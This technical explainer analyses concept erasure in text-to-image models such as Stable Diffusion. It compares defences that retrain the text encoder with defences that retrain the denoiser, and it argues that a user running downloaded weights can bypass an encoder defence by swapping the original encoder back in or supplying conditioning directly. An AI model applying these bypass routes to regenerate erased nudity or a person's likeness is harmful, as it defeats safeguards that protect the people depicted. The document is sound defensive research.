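# Whether a robust text encoder can protect an image model whose denoiser accepts any embedding

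## How a prompt steers an image model, and what concept erasure changes

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It has two main networks. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), and the denoiser turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by those vectors. Developers use concept erasure techniques to change a trained model to stop it from producing a certain artist's style, a person's face, an object or sexual content. Some of the strongest reported techniques retrain only the text encoder. But anyone with a copy of the model can choose which parts to run, and the denoiser accepts vectors from any source. The question is whether a safeguard in the text encoder can protect the denoiser.

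The parts are separate even as files. The university research group CompVis released *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the public download of a model that much erasure research uses. Its tokenizer, text encoder, denoiser, image decoder and safety filter each have their own folder. The filter censors pictures after the model has made them. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that users can easily disable this filter, because both the code and the weights, the numbers that a network acquires in training, are public. It proposes changing the weights instead.

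### From words to picture

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* traces the prompt "A picture of a puppy" through Stable Diffusion 1.4. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 entries; "puppy" is 6829. The tokenizer adds a start marker and an end marker and, as *STEDiff* (2026) describes, repeats the end marker until the sequence fills 77 positions. It cuts off any text that doesn't fit.

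For each token, the model then looks up a token vector of 768 numbers in a table. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes this step as a lookup by index, so at this stage the vector for "puppy" is the same in every prompt. The model adds another vector to it that marks the token's position in the sequence.

The sums pass through the layers of the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes this encoder as a transformer with masked self-attention, which means the vector at each position takes in information from earlier positions but not later ones. Jonathan Whitaker shows the effect in his notebook by replacing the token vector for "puppy" with the one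 for "cat". The encoder's output changes at that position and all later ones, but not at earlier ones, and the finished picture no longer shows a puppy.

The text encoder outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. This array, called the conditioning, is the only information about the prompt that the denoiser receives.

The text encoder mixes earlier positions into later ones, so the trace of a word can end up far from where the word stood, and a token's importance before encoding need not match its importance afterwards. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training image almost exactly. When they blanked the vectors at the positions of the prompt's words and kept the end marker and padding, the pictures stayed close to the originals. They scored 0.42 on a similarity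 measure where Kim and No take values near 0.5 to mean little visible difference. When they kept the words' vectors and blanked the end marker and padding, the score fell to 0.04. Memorised prompts are an unusual sample, however, and *Padding Tone* (2025) found that two later versions, Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, ignore the padding.

The image begins as noise, an array of 4 × 64 × 64 random numbers. The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then enlarges it. It predicts the noise in the array, and a scheduler removes part of that noise. The notebook's first example runs this cycle 30 times. A decoder then expands the cleaned array into an image of 512 × 512 pixels, which holds 48 times as many numbers.

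The conditioning enters at every step, through layers known as cross-attention. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, define such a layer in terms that amount to

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(x_t),\quad K=W_K\,z,\quad V=W_V\,z.$$

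Here $\varphi(x_t)$ is the denoiser's internal features of the partly denoised image, $z$ is the conditioning, $d$ is the length of a key vector, and the three $W$ are matrices set during training. Each region of the image yields a query, which is a row of $Q$, and each of the 77 conditioning vectors yields a key and a value. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every region against every conditioning vector, the softmax turns each region's scores into weights that sum to one, and each region receives the values mixed in those proportions. The formulas treat $z$ as an array of numbers and contain no term that identifies the prompt or encoder that produced it.

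### The training loss, and guidance

To train the denoiser, developers take a captioned image, add a known amount of noise to its compressed form, and adjust the network until it predicts that noise well. In the notation above, the loss they minimise is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,p,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,\,t,\,\tau(p)\big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $x_0$ is the compressed training image and $p$ is its caption. The noise $\epsilon$ is random, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The step $t$ sets how much of it is added, and $x_t$ is the noised result. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, estimates $\epsilon$. The text encoder $\tau$ turns the caption into the conditioning $\tau(p)$. The double bars measure the squared error, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over images, captions, steps and draws of noise.

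Rombach and colleagues trained the encoder and the denoiser together to minimise this loss. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists the alternative of using a pretrained encoder and keeping it frozen. Stable Diffusion was trained this second way, with a fixed, pretrained CLIP encoder, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. Training therefore fitted the denoiser to the output of an existing network that anyone can obtain without Stable Diffusion. Whitaker's notebook loads the encoder from OpenAI's own release and only the denoiser and the decoder from CompVis.

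A model that merely follows this loss tends to follow prompts loosely. The usual correction is classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans set out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). At each step the same denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt's conditioning $z$ and one with a neutral conditioning $z_\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

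$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z_\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z_\varnothing)\right],\qquad \alpha>1.$$

In Stable Diffusion, the neutral conditioning is the encoder's output for an empty prompt, $z_\varnothing=\tau(\text{""})$ (*DiG-IN*, 2023). CompVis dropped the text from 10% of the training examples in the last stage of training to prepare the denoiser for this input. Because the empty prompt also goes through the encoder, retraining the encoder may shift the neutral conditioning too.

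### Four places to supply input

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, write a text-to-image model as

$$M=G\circ\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the text encoder and $G$ is everything after it: the denoiser with its cross-attention layers, and the decoder. The prompt goes through $\tau$, and $G$ takes over from the conditioning. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can supply input at four places.

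| Input | What it consists of in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | What still processes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Up to 77 tokens from a fixed vocabulary | Table lookup, encoder layers, then $G$ |
| Token vectors | Any 768 numbers per position | Encoder layers, then $G$ |
| Conditioning | Any 77 × 768 numbers | $G$ alone |
| Starting noise | Any 4 × 64 × 64 numbers | $G$ alone |

Ordinary interfaces let users set the prompt and perhaps a seed for the noise. The other inputs can also be changed without specialised tools, and people do so for harmless purposes. Gal and colleagues took three to five pictures of an object and searched for a token vector that made the model depict it. The vector works like a new word, although it matches no entry in the vocabulary, and the model's weights don't change. Whitaker averaged the conditioning for "A mouse" with the conditioning for "A leopard" and generated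 a picture from the blend, an array that neither prompt produces. He also started a run from a noised photograph of a macaw instead of pure noise, and the new picture kept some of the photograph's colours and structure.

Anyone who has the model's weights can retrain them. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) call fine-tuning on enough example images a trivial way to bring back an erased concept. They exclude this method by assuming an attacker who has the weights but may not change them. That attacker can change only the four inputs in the table.

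Newer models still have a $\tau$, but it is more complicated. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder to Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also use several encoders, including T5, which was trained on text alone. For these models, $\tau$ stands for all the encoders together and $z$ for their combined output. In denoisers that use cross-attention, the text vectors stay the same from the first step to the last. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, according to *Padding Tone*, picture and text vectors instead update each other through joint self-attention. This happens inside $G$, but the initial values still come from outside $G$. Farashah and colleagues apply the same $M=G\circ\tau$ to both designs. When they put encoders retrained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into a FLUX model without further training, attacks through text succeeded less often there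 too.

### What erasure changes

Farashah and colleagues also define erasure. Let $\phi_c$ equal 1 if a picture shows the concept $c$ and 0 if it does not. An erased model should rarely produce pictures with $\phi_c=1$ from prompts that used to elicit the concept, and it should behave like the original on everything unrelated. These requirements conflict because a heavy-handed edit damages neighbouring content, while a cautious one leaves ways to elicit the concept.

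For any conditioning $z$, the chance that the concept appears is

$$h^*(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_c(G(z))\right],$$

an average over the starting noise. As long as $G$ stays frozen, $h^*$ is a fixed function. Retraining the encoder changes which $z$ a prompt leads to; it does not change what the denoiser makes of any given $z$. The definition of erasure, for its part, averages over prompts, and over noise drawn independently of them. That describes a person who types text and lets the machine draw the noise. It leaves open what happens when someone chooses the conditioning or the noise directly.

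The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, shows how an edit to the weights works. They start from a target distribution over images,

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{0}(x)}{P_{0}(c_e\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

in which $P_0$ belongs to the original model, $c_e$ names the concept to erase and $\eta$ sets the strength. The more confidently the original model would attach the label $c_e$ to an image, the less likely that image becomes. Taking logarithms and gradients, and using Bayes' rule to replace $P_0(c_e\mid x)$ by the ratio of $P_0(x\mid c_e)$ to $P_0(x)$, gives an expression in quantities that a denoiser can estimate, because its noise prediction corresponds, up to scale, to such a gradient. The target for the new noise prediction is then

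$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{0}(x_t,z_\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{0}(x_t,z_e)-\epsilon_{0}(x_t,z_\varnothing)\right],$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is a frozen copy of the original denoiser, $z_e$ is the original conditioning for the concept's name, and the step $t$ is left out for brevity. This is guidance with the sign reversed: the prediction moves away from the concept by as much as it would otherwise have moved towards it. Training minimises

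$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,\tau(c_e)\big)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The method needs no image dataset. The model being trained generates partly denoised images of the concept, and the frozen copy makes the two predictions that are combined into the target.

The loss contains two sets of adjustable weights, $\theta$ in the denoiser and those inside $\tau$. Gandikota and colleagues adjusted $\theta$, in two variants. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, which the project's web page calls a "gateway for text conditioning", and it removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. ESD-u retrains the other layers and acts even when the prompt doesn't mention the concept, so they preferred it for erasing nudity. They wrote that the erasure "cannot be circumvented" even by a user with access to the weights, but Pham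 and colleagues contradicted this claim within the year.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tried the same objective on the text encoder. They left the denoiser unchanged and trained the encoder $\tau$ until the concept's name produced conditioning from which the denoiser generates something else.

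### Measuring the result

Comparisons between the two places rest mostly on two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a classifier finds the erased concept in the output; lower is better for the defender. The rate depends on the classifier and the attack, so rates from different papers are of little use for comparison. Farashah and colleagues use a nudity detector with a confidence threshold of 0.6 for most of their prompt sets and 0.45 for one of them. They report an average of 32.62% for ESD against three sets of ready-made adversarial prompts. Zhang and colleagues report 73.24% for ESD, using an attack that searches for prompts against the erased model itself.

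The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how far generated images are from real ones as a group. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features, and the metric treats each group of vectors as a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. In erasure research the generated pictures come from harmless captions, so that a rise in FID reveals collateral damage. These figures do not travel well either. Zhang and colleagues, using 10,000 captions, give the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 an FID of 16.70. Farashah and colleagues, with 5,000 samples, give it none and report 5.52 for a lightly edited version, which suggests that they compared with the original model's pictures and not with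 photographs.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on nudity, attacks through text succeeded 100% of the time against the unmodified model. Applying ESD to the denoiser lowered the success rate to 73.24% and raised the FID only from 16.70 to 18.18. Applying it to the text encoder lowered the success rate to 3.52%, but the FID rose to 59.10 and the model's pictures of everything else became much worse. Zhang and colleagues then combined adversarial training of the encoder with a penalty for lost image quality.

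## What robust text encoders achieve against attacks through text

Applying ESD to the text encoder gives a low attack success rate, but this proves little by itself, since an encoder that garbles every prompt would also resist attacks. The case for defending the encoder depends on achieving a low attack success rate while preserving image quality. Zhang and colleagues came close in 2024 with AdvUnlearn, and several groups have since improved on it. They aim to build a robust text encoder, which is retrained so that even prompts designed to recover an erased concept fail to do so.

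### Training against an attacker

ESD trains only on the concept's name. Attackers look for other wordings that lead to the same pictures, which ESD's loss doesn't cover. AdvUnlearn addresses this with adversarial training, a method from image classification in which developers attack a model while they train it and then train it on the inputs that fooled it.

For erasure this gives two nested problems. Let $\tau$ be the original encoder, $\tau'$ the copy in training, and $\epsilon_0$ the denoiser, which stays as it was. The inner problem is a search:

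$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p\,\in\,B(c_e)}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\tau',p).$$

Here $B(c_e)$ is the set of inputs that stay within a fixed distance of the concept's name. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is small when $p$ makes the model in training behave as the original model did when asked for the concept. So $p^{*}$ is the input that currently does most to bring the concept back. The outer problem then updates the encoder:

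$$\min_{\tau'}\ \ \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\tau',p^{*})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\left\|\epsilon_0\big(x_t,\tau'(q)\big)-\epsilon_0\big(x_t,\tau(q)\big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The first term is the ESD loss, applied to $p^{*}$ instead of the plain name. The second penalises any change in the noise that the denoiser predicts for ordinary prompts $q$. Training alternates between the two problems, so once the encoder blocks one way of recovering the concept, the search looks for another. The search also works on token vectors, so it can try inputs that match no real word.

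The ordinary prompts are 243 short phrases of the form "a photo of" plus an object. Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove any that might lead to nudity. Without this filtering, attacks succeeded 38.03% of the time instead of 21.13%, presumably because the second term preserved some of what the first was meant to remove.

The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between robustness and image quality. Attack success fell to 13.18% with a light penalty but was 36.63% with a heavy one. The heavy penalty produced images that matched their prompts better, with a CLIP score (a measure of that match, where higher is better) of 0.300 against 0.282. The unmodified model scores 0.311. Adversarial training made the trade-off between erasure and quality much more favourable but didn't remove it.

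### Encoder or denoiser

AdvUnlearn's objective can be used to train either the text encoder or the denoiser, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the two directly. The figures are for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, under an attack that searches for new prompts against each defended model.

| Method | Network retrained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
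| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The main evidence is in the last two rows, where the encoder version let through about a third as many attacks as the denoiser version at nearly the same picture quality. The rates are consistent with a test of 142 prompts, in which the attack would have succeeded 92 times against the denoiser version and 30 times against the encoder version, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Adversarial training of the denoiser without the quality penalty had brought attack success down to 43.48%, with an FID of 26.48. Adding the penalty restored picture quality but removed most of the robustness.

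Other concepts followed the same pattern. When Van Gogh's style was erased, the attack succeeded 2% of the time against the AdvUnlearn encoder and 36% against ESD, which erases the concept in the denoiser. For churches, the figures were 6% and 60%. The FID scores of the Van Gogh and church encoders were 16.96 and 18.06, close to the original model's.

Zhang and colleagues chose the encoder because it has fewer weights than the denoiser, trains faster, and can serve other models built around the same encoder. They also cite work by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues, who found that visual attributes in the encoder depend mainly on its early layers. In the denoiser, the same attributes are spread over many layers and are harder to remove cleanly. AdvUnlearn's results support this only in part. Retraining the first layer was enough for styles and objects, but robustness on nudity kept improving as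 Zhang and colleagues retrained more layers.

Another, simpler reason is that an encoder defence only has to map dangerous prompts to embeddings that the denoiser already turns into harmless images. A denoiser defence has to change what the network generates across a whole region of embeddings without affecting neighbouring regions.

The table compares one recipe applied to the encoder and to the denoiser, but another method has made the denoiser more robust. SalUn, which retrains the denoiser weights with the most influence on the concept, held the same attack's success rate to 11.27% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, compared with 21.13% for AdvUnlearn. They prefer AdvUnlearn because SalUn's images were worse, with an FID of 33.62. Ahn and Jung (2025) found a smaller gap in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, with an FID of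 21.14 for SalUn and 18.94 for AdvUnlearn, and SalUn's images matched their prompts slightly better. The evidence therefore favours the encoder as the place to add robustness against text with less loss of image quality, but it doesn't show that a denoiser can't be robust.

### Making two kinds of prompt look alike

AdvUnlearn takes about 15 hours to train, according to Farashah and colleagues, because each update requires running an attack first. Their method, TEA (Text Encoder Alignment, August 2026), uses no attacks in training and takes about five seconds.

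The training data starts with 50 explicit prompts written by a language model. Each has five "anchor" prompts that keep the scene but remove the nudity, so a nude figure in a garden becomes a figure in a summer dress in a garden. Two networks then train against each other. A small discriminator takes one of the encoder's output vectors at a time and predicts whether it came from an explicit prompt or an anchor. The encoder learns to make the discriminator classify explicit prompts as anchors. If nothing in the vectors distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, the denoiser gets no information that nudity was requested.

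An encoder could also win this game by making all prompts alike, so a preservation loss holds the anchors in place:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,i}\left[1-\cos\big(\tau'(a)_i,\ \tau(a)_i\big)\right].$$

The first term is low when the encoder fools the discriminator. The second compares the new and old vectors at each position $i$ of an anchor prompt $a$ and is zero when they point the same way.

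Because the encoder mixes words together, Farashah and colleagues first align every position of the prompt, including words such as "garden" that both versions share. When they aligned only the words that named the concept, average attack success rose from 1.14% to 11.76%. The concept evidently reaches the denoiser through the later words as well. It could also do so through the padding, which TEA's training leaves out. The low attack rates suggest that this omission matters little in practice, perhaps because the same weights produce the vectors at every position.

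Against three sets of ready-made attack prompts, the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 1.14% with TEA, 1.38% with AdvUnlearn and 92.58% with no protection. The choice of judge can change results far more than the small difference between TEA and AdvUnlearn. On one set of prompts, the usual nudity detector flagged 67.90% of the pictures from an unprotected FLUX model, while a vision-language model trained to rate safety flagged 11.50% of the same pictures. TEA's main advantages over AdvUnlearn are its speed and its better results on ordinary pictures, where its CLIP score was 30.72 against 29.17 (here on a scale of 100, with 31.45 for the original model).

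On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, TEA lowered the average attack success rate from 42.79% to 7.49%, while the two other defences compared left it near 25%. TEA's reduction of about 82% was smaller than the reduction of about 99% it achieved on the older model.

A harder test involved ten erased celebrities and an attack that used full access to the model's weights to search for prompts. The attack recovered an identity in 4% of 50 pictures against TEA and in 38% against GLoCE, a method that adds small switchable modules to the denoiser. On ordinary prompts, without an attack, GLoCE had scored slightly better overall than TEA.

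### What TEA's bound covers

Farashah and colleagues also prove an inequality. It concerns two distributions of prompts: concept prompts, which elicited the concept from the original model, and concept-free prompts, which did not. The retrained encoder turns these into two distributions of conditioning, $D_c$ and $D_{\neg c}$. Recall that $h^{*}(z)$ is the chance that the unchanged denoiser shows the concept when given conditioning $z$. Let $R_c$ be the average of $h^{*}$ over $D_c$, and $R_{\neg c}$ its average over $D_{\neg c}$. Then

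$$R_c\ \le\ R_{\neg c}+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}(D_{\neg c},D_c),$$

where

$$d_{\mathcal H}(D_{\neg c},D_c)=2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal H}\left|\Pr_{z\sim D_{\neg c}}[\eta(z)=1]-\Pr_{z\sim D_c}[\eta(z)=1]\right|.$$

The divergence $d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how well the best yes-or-no classifier in a family $\mathcal H$ can separate the two distributions. It ranges from 0, when no classifier can distinguish them, to 2, when at least one classifier separates them perfectly.

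The proof starts with a classifier that tests whether $h^{*}(z)$ is above a threshold $t$. The inequality assumes that $\mathcal H$ contains this classifier for every $t$, so the share of conditioning above the threshold can differ between the two distributions by at most half the divergence. Since $h^{*}$ lies between 0 and 1, its average equals the integral of that share over $t$ from 0 to 1, so the two averages also differ by at most half the divergence.

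The two terms on the right correspond to the two parts of the training loss. The preservation part keeps $R_{\neg c}$ near zero, because harmless prompts still produce harmless pictures. Training against the discriminator is meant to shrink the divergence.

The inequality limits an average over the concept prompts. If one concept prompt in a thousand always produces the concept and the others never do, $R_c$ is only 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that prompt succeeds every time. The limit also applies only to that distribution of prompts. Strings produced by an attack form a different distribution with its own divergence, and TEA trains on ordinary sentences. The inequality therefore does not guarantee TEA's low rates against attack prompts, which are an experimental finding.

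The derivation also assumes that the denoiser is unchanged, that the starting noise is drawn independently of the prompt, and that all conditioning comes from the retrained encoder. It does not limit $h^{*}$ for conditioning from any other source.

Even within those limits, nobody has measured the divergence in the formula. The family $\mathcal H$ has to include thresholds on $h^{*}$, which depends on everything the denoiser does. Farashah and colleagues took a simpler measurement. They averaged each prompt's vectors into one and tested how well a linear classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt. Separability fell at every layer of the encoder, most in the last layers, while explicit prompts remained easy to tell from unrelated captions. This is good evidence that the training worked as intended, but the denoiser receives all the vectors and is not linear, so it may still be able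 to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

### Other ways to retrain the encoder

Several other groups have reached low attack success rates by changing the encoder in quite different ways, which suggests that changing the encoder matters more than the method used to change it.

Ahn and Jung's method, DES (Distorting Embedding Space), trains the text encoder to map each unsafe prompt to a new target vector. To get the target, they take the safe prompt vector least similar to the unsafe prompt's vector and subtract the direction that represents "nudity". Training also keeps the vectors of safe prompts the same and maps the word "nudity" to the vector of an empty prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DES reduced average attack success across four sets of ready-made prompts from 78.04% to 0.52%.

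*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) trains the text encoder to turn the vectors of unsafe prompts roughly at right angles to their original direction, with no specific target, while keeping those of safe prompts in place. The training doesn't use the denoiser. Across three kinds of attack, it removed at least 98.4% of the exposed body parts that a detector had counted in the original model's pictures. A side experiment helps explain why such a crude rule works. Changing the direction of unsafe prompts' vectors while keeping their length removed 99.3% of the detected nudity, but increasing the length by the same amount while keeping the direction removed only 35.7%.

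*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) introduces HiRM, which updates only the text encoder's first block to push the concept's vectors at the final block in a random or chosen direction. An earlier variant that steered the first block's output almost eliminated nudity but ruined the pictures, reducing the CLIP score from the original 0.310 to 0.187. The better version of HiRM cut the success rate of a prompt-search attack for nudity from 78.17% to 19.01%, and pairing the encoder with a concept-erased denoiser generally lowered attack success rates further.

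None of these three trains on attack prompts, yet all resist them. Ahn and Jung's explanation is that attack prompts relied on the same region of conditioning as plain requests, so moving the plain requests out of that region moved the attack prompts too. In the original encoder, the vectors of attack prompts pointed in broadly the same direction as the vector for "nudity", however strange the text looked. After training, they pointed away from it.

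### How far the tests favour the encoder

Ahn and Jung tested the same defences against ready-made attack prompts and against an attack that searches for new prompts for each defended model. Both columns below show results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Defence | Network retrained | Ready-made prompts, average of four sets | Prompts found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 78.04% | 95.78% |
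| ESD | Denoiser | 15.40% | 60.56% |
| SalUn | Denoiser | 3.02% | 24.65% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.44% | 19.72% |
| DES | Text encoder | 0.52% | 18.31% |

The encoder defences do better in both columns, but their attack success rates of around 1% come from the easier test. Against a search, about one attempt in five still succeeds, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for AdvUnlearn and Lee and colleagues found for HiRM. On that harder test, the encoder defences lead SalUn by about five or six percentage points.

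Ready-made prompts may make an encoder defence look stronger than it is. Hu and colleagues describe two widely used sets, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, as products of a search for text that a stand-in encoder places close to an explicit prompt. If the stand-in resembles the original encoder, these prompts depend on how the original maps text to embeddings. ESD and SalUn keep the original encoder, so the denoiser still receives the intended embedding. A retrained encoder maps the same prompt to a different embedding, so the attack fails at the encoder. This explanation fits the rise in the rate between the two columns, which is about fourfold for ESD and thirty-fivefold for DES, although ratios of such small numbers exaggerate the difference.

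A search against the defended model removes that advantage, but a more basic one remains because every attack in the table supplies text, and all text goes through the encoder. An encoder's reachable set is the conditioning it can produce from some prompt. An encoder defence succeeds if this set avoids the places where $h^{*}$ is high, whereas a denoiser defence has to lower $h^{*}$ itself. A text-based test gives the same low number in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a concept removed from the denoiser from one that no prompt can reach.

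Liu and Mu, in *Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples* (2025), write that after training with their encoder method, "the model cannot find the correct condition". Even a "white-box" attacker is usually restricted in this research, although the term suggests otherwise. Farashah and colleagues' white-box attacker, for example, can read all the weights but uses them to write a better prompt.

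*M-ErasureBench* (2025) criticizes researchers for testing most erasure methods only on text prompts, and it adds tests with learned embeddings and with starting noise recovered from images. AdvUnlearn does worse when attacks go just beyond the vocabulary by using learned token vectors, which bring nudity back in 39.44% of attempts.

Most people, though, reach an image model through text. They type a prompt into a website or an app, and the company's servers generate the picture. For them, a concept that no prompt can reach is the same as one the model lacks. The I2P benchmark, a collection of prompts that real users wrote without trying to attack a defence, shows what such people would see. Ahn and Jung's detector counted 851 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures for these prompts, 105 with ESD in the denoiser, 27 with AdvUnlearn and 16 with DES. Most of what remained with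 DES was feet, bellies and armpits. Tests through text are the right ones for such a service, and the retrained encoder doesn't make pictures take longer to generate. Lee and colleagues give "provider- or platform-controlled deployments" as their intended use.

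## The bypass argument, premise by premise

A company that runs an image model on its own servers decides which encoder processes each prompt. Someone who has downloaded the weights makes that decision themselves. The case against relying on a robust text encoder in a downloaded model takes four steps:

1. The attacker runs the model on their own machine.
2. The denoiser accepts any conditioning of the right shape.
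3. The defence left the denoiser unchanged.
4. So whatever the denoiser could draw before the defence, it can still draw.

The last step is a deduction from the first three, not an experimental result. How much it matters depends on whether the premises hold for real releases and on how hard it is to find conditioning that brings the concept back. Here, "encoder bypass" means giving the denoiser conditioning that did not come from the released text encoder.

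### What retraining the encoder leaves alone

Let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of all arrays that the denoiser accepts as conditioning. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 these are all arrays of 77 × 768 numbers, or 59,136 numbers in total. In this notation, the reachable set of an encoder $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau)=\{\tau(p): p \text{ is a prompt}\}.$$

This set is finite, because the vocabulary and the length of a prompt are both limited. With $h^*(z)$ again the chance that conditioning $z$ yields the concept, the worst case for the defender is

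$$\max_{z\in R(\tau)}h^*(z)\ \text{ against text alone,}\qquad \sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}h^*(z)\ \text{ against an attacker who chooses } z,$$

where sup can be read as "maximum". Retraining replaces $R(\tau)$ with a new set $R(\tau')$, so the left-hand quantity can fall a long way. The right-hand quantity doesn't depend on the encoder at all, so no amount of encoder training can lower it. And since the original reachable set lies inside $\mathcal Z$,

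$$\sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}h^*(z)\ \ge\ \max_{p}\,h^*(\tau(p)).$$

An attacker who chooses the conditioning can therefore do at least as well as the best prompt did against the undefended model.

The derivation of TEA's bound relies on the same fact. Farashah and colleagues describe $h^*$ as "a fixed function". This also means that the conditioning that concept prompts used to produce is as dangerous as before.

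Classifier-free guidance complicates this slightly, because the denoiser also receives an array for the empty prompt. If retraining the text encoder shifts that array, the picture made from a given $z$ can change even though the denoiser's weights do not. So $h^*$ is fixed only as a function of both arrays. The argument still holds, because an attacker who can supply one array can supply the other.

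### A one-number example

Suppose the conditioning is a single number from 0 to 10. The denoiser shows the concept with probability 0.02 when the number is below 7 and with probability 0.95 when it is 7 or higher. The original encoder maps the concept's name to 8. The robust encoder maps every prompt, however strange, to a number below 6.

| Highest chance of the concept | Original encoder | Robust encoder |
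|---|---|---|
| Attacker who can only write prompts | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Attacker who chooses the number | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the original encoder, the plain prompt gives 8 and the concept appears 95% of the time. With the robust encoder, no prompt gives more than 6, so even an unlimited search through text produces the concept only 2% of the time. An attacker who chooses the number directly can enter 8 in either case. The bottom row would improve only if the denoiser were changed to produce the concept less than 95% of the time at 8.

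The example understates how hard it is for an attacker to find a dangerous input. A number picked at random would be 7 or above 30% of the time. In a space of 59,136 dimensions, most arrays are unlike anything in the denoiser's training, so a random one would probably produce a meaningless picture. The existence of dangerous conditioning therefore doesn't show that anyone can find it.

### Putting the original encoder back

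For most models, the attacker doesn't have to find a suitable embedding by optimisation. The simplest bypass is the encoder swap, in which the attacker runs the original text encoder in place of the robust one. The original encoder, which sends the concept's name to 8 in the example above, turns an ordinary sentence into suitable conditioning.

The bypass works because the original encoder is public and the denoiser learned to generate images from its output. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) describes the combination of a frozen encoder, a separate denoiser and an image autoencoder as the dominant design, and attributes this partly to how easily developers can integrate different pretrained encoders.

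Swapping the old encoder $\tau$ back in also recovers the original model $M$ exactly, because the remainder $G$ is unchanged and $M = G\circ\tau$. The same prompt, settings and starting noise give the same picture, apart from rounding errors. Each paper's results for the undefended model should therefore hold after a swap. The attack success rate would return from 21.13% to 100% for AdvUnlearn on nudity, and from 1.14% to 92.58% for TEA against ready-made prompts. These rates are deductions from the two systems being identical, and reaching them takes no more adversarial skill than attacking the undefended model did.

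Zhang and colleagues describe their encoder as "plug-and-play", and their public release carries the tag "unlearned-text-encoder". A user protects a copy of Stable Diffusion by loading this encoder in place of the usual one, so an attacker can remove the protection by loading the usual one again.

The swap would be harder if the original encoder were secret. Suppose a developer trained the encoder and the denoiser together, as Rombach and colleagues did, but released only a robust version of the encoder with the unchanged denoiser. The highest value of $h^*$ is the same whether or not the original encoder is public, but the attacker would have to search for good conditioning or build a substitute encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX all use encoders that the public can download.

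### Why robust encoders fit other models

Researchers have moved robust encoders into models the encoders were not trained for, to show that the defences are convenient. The results are also good evidence for the second premise.

| Robust encoder | Moved to | Attack success, model's own encoder | Attack success, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn, trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% |
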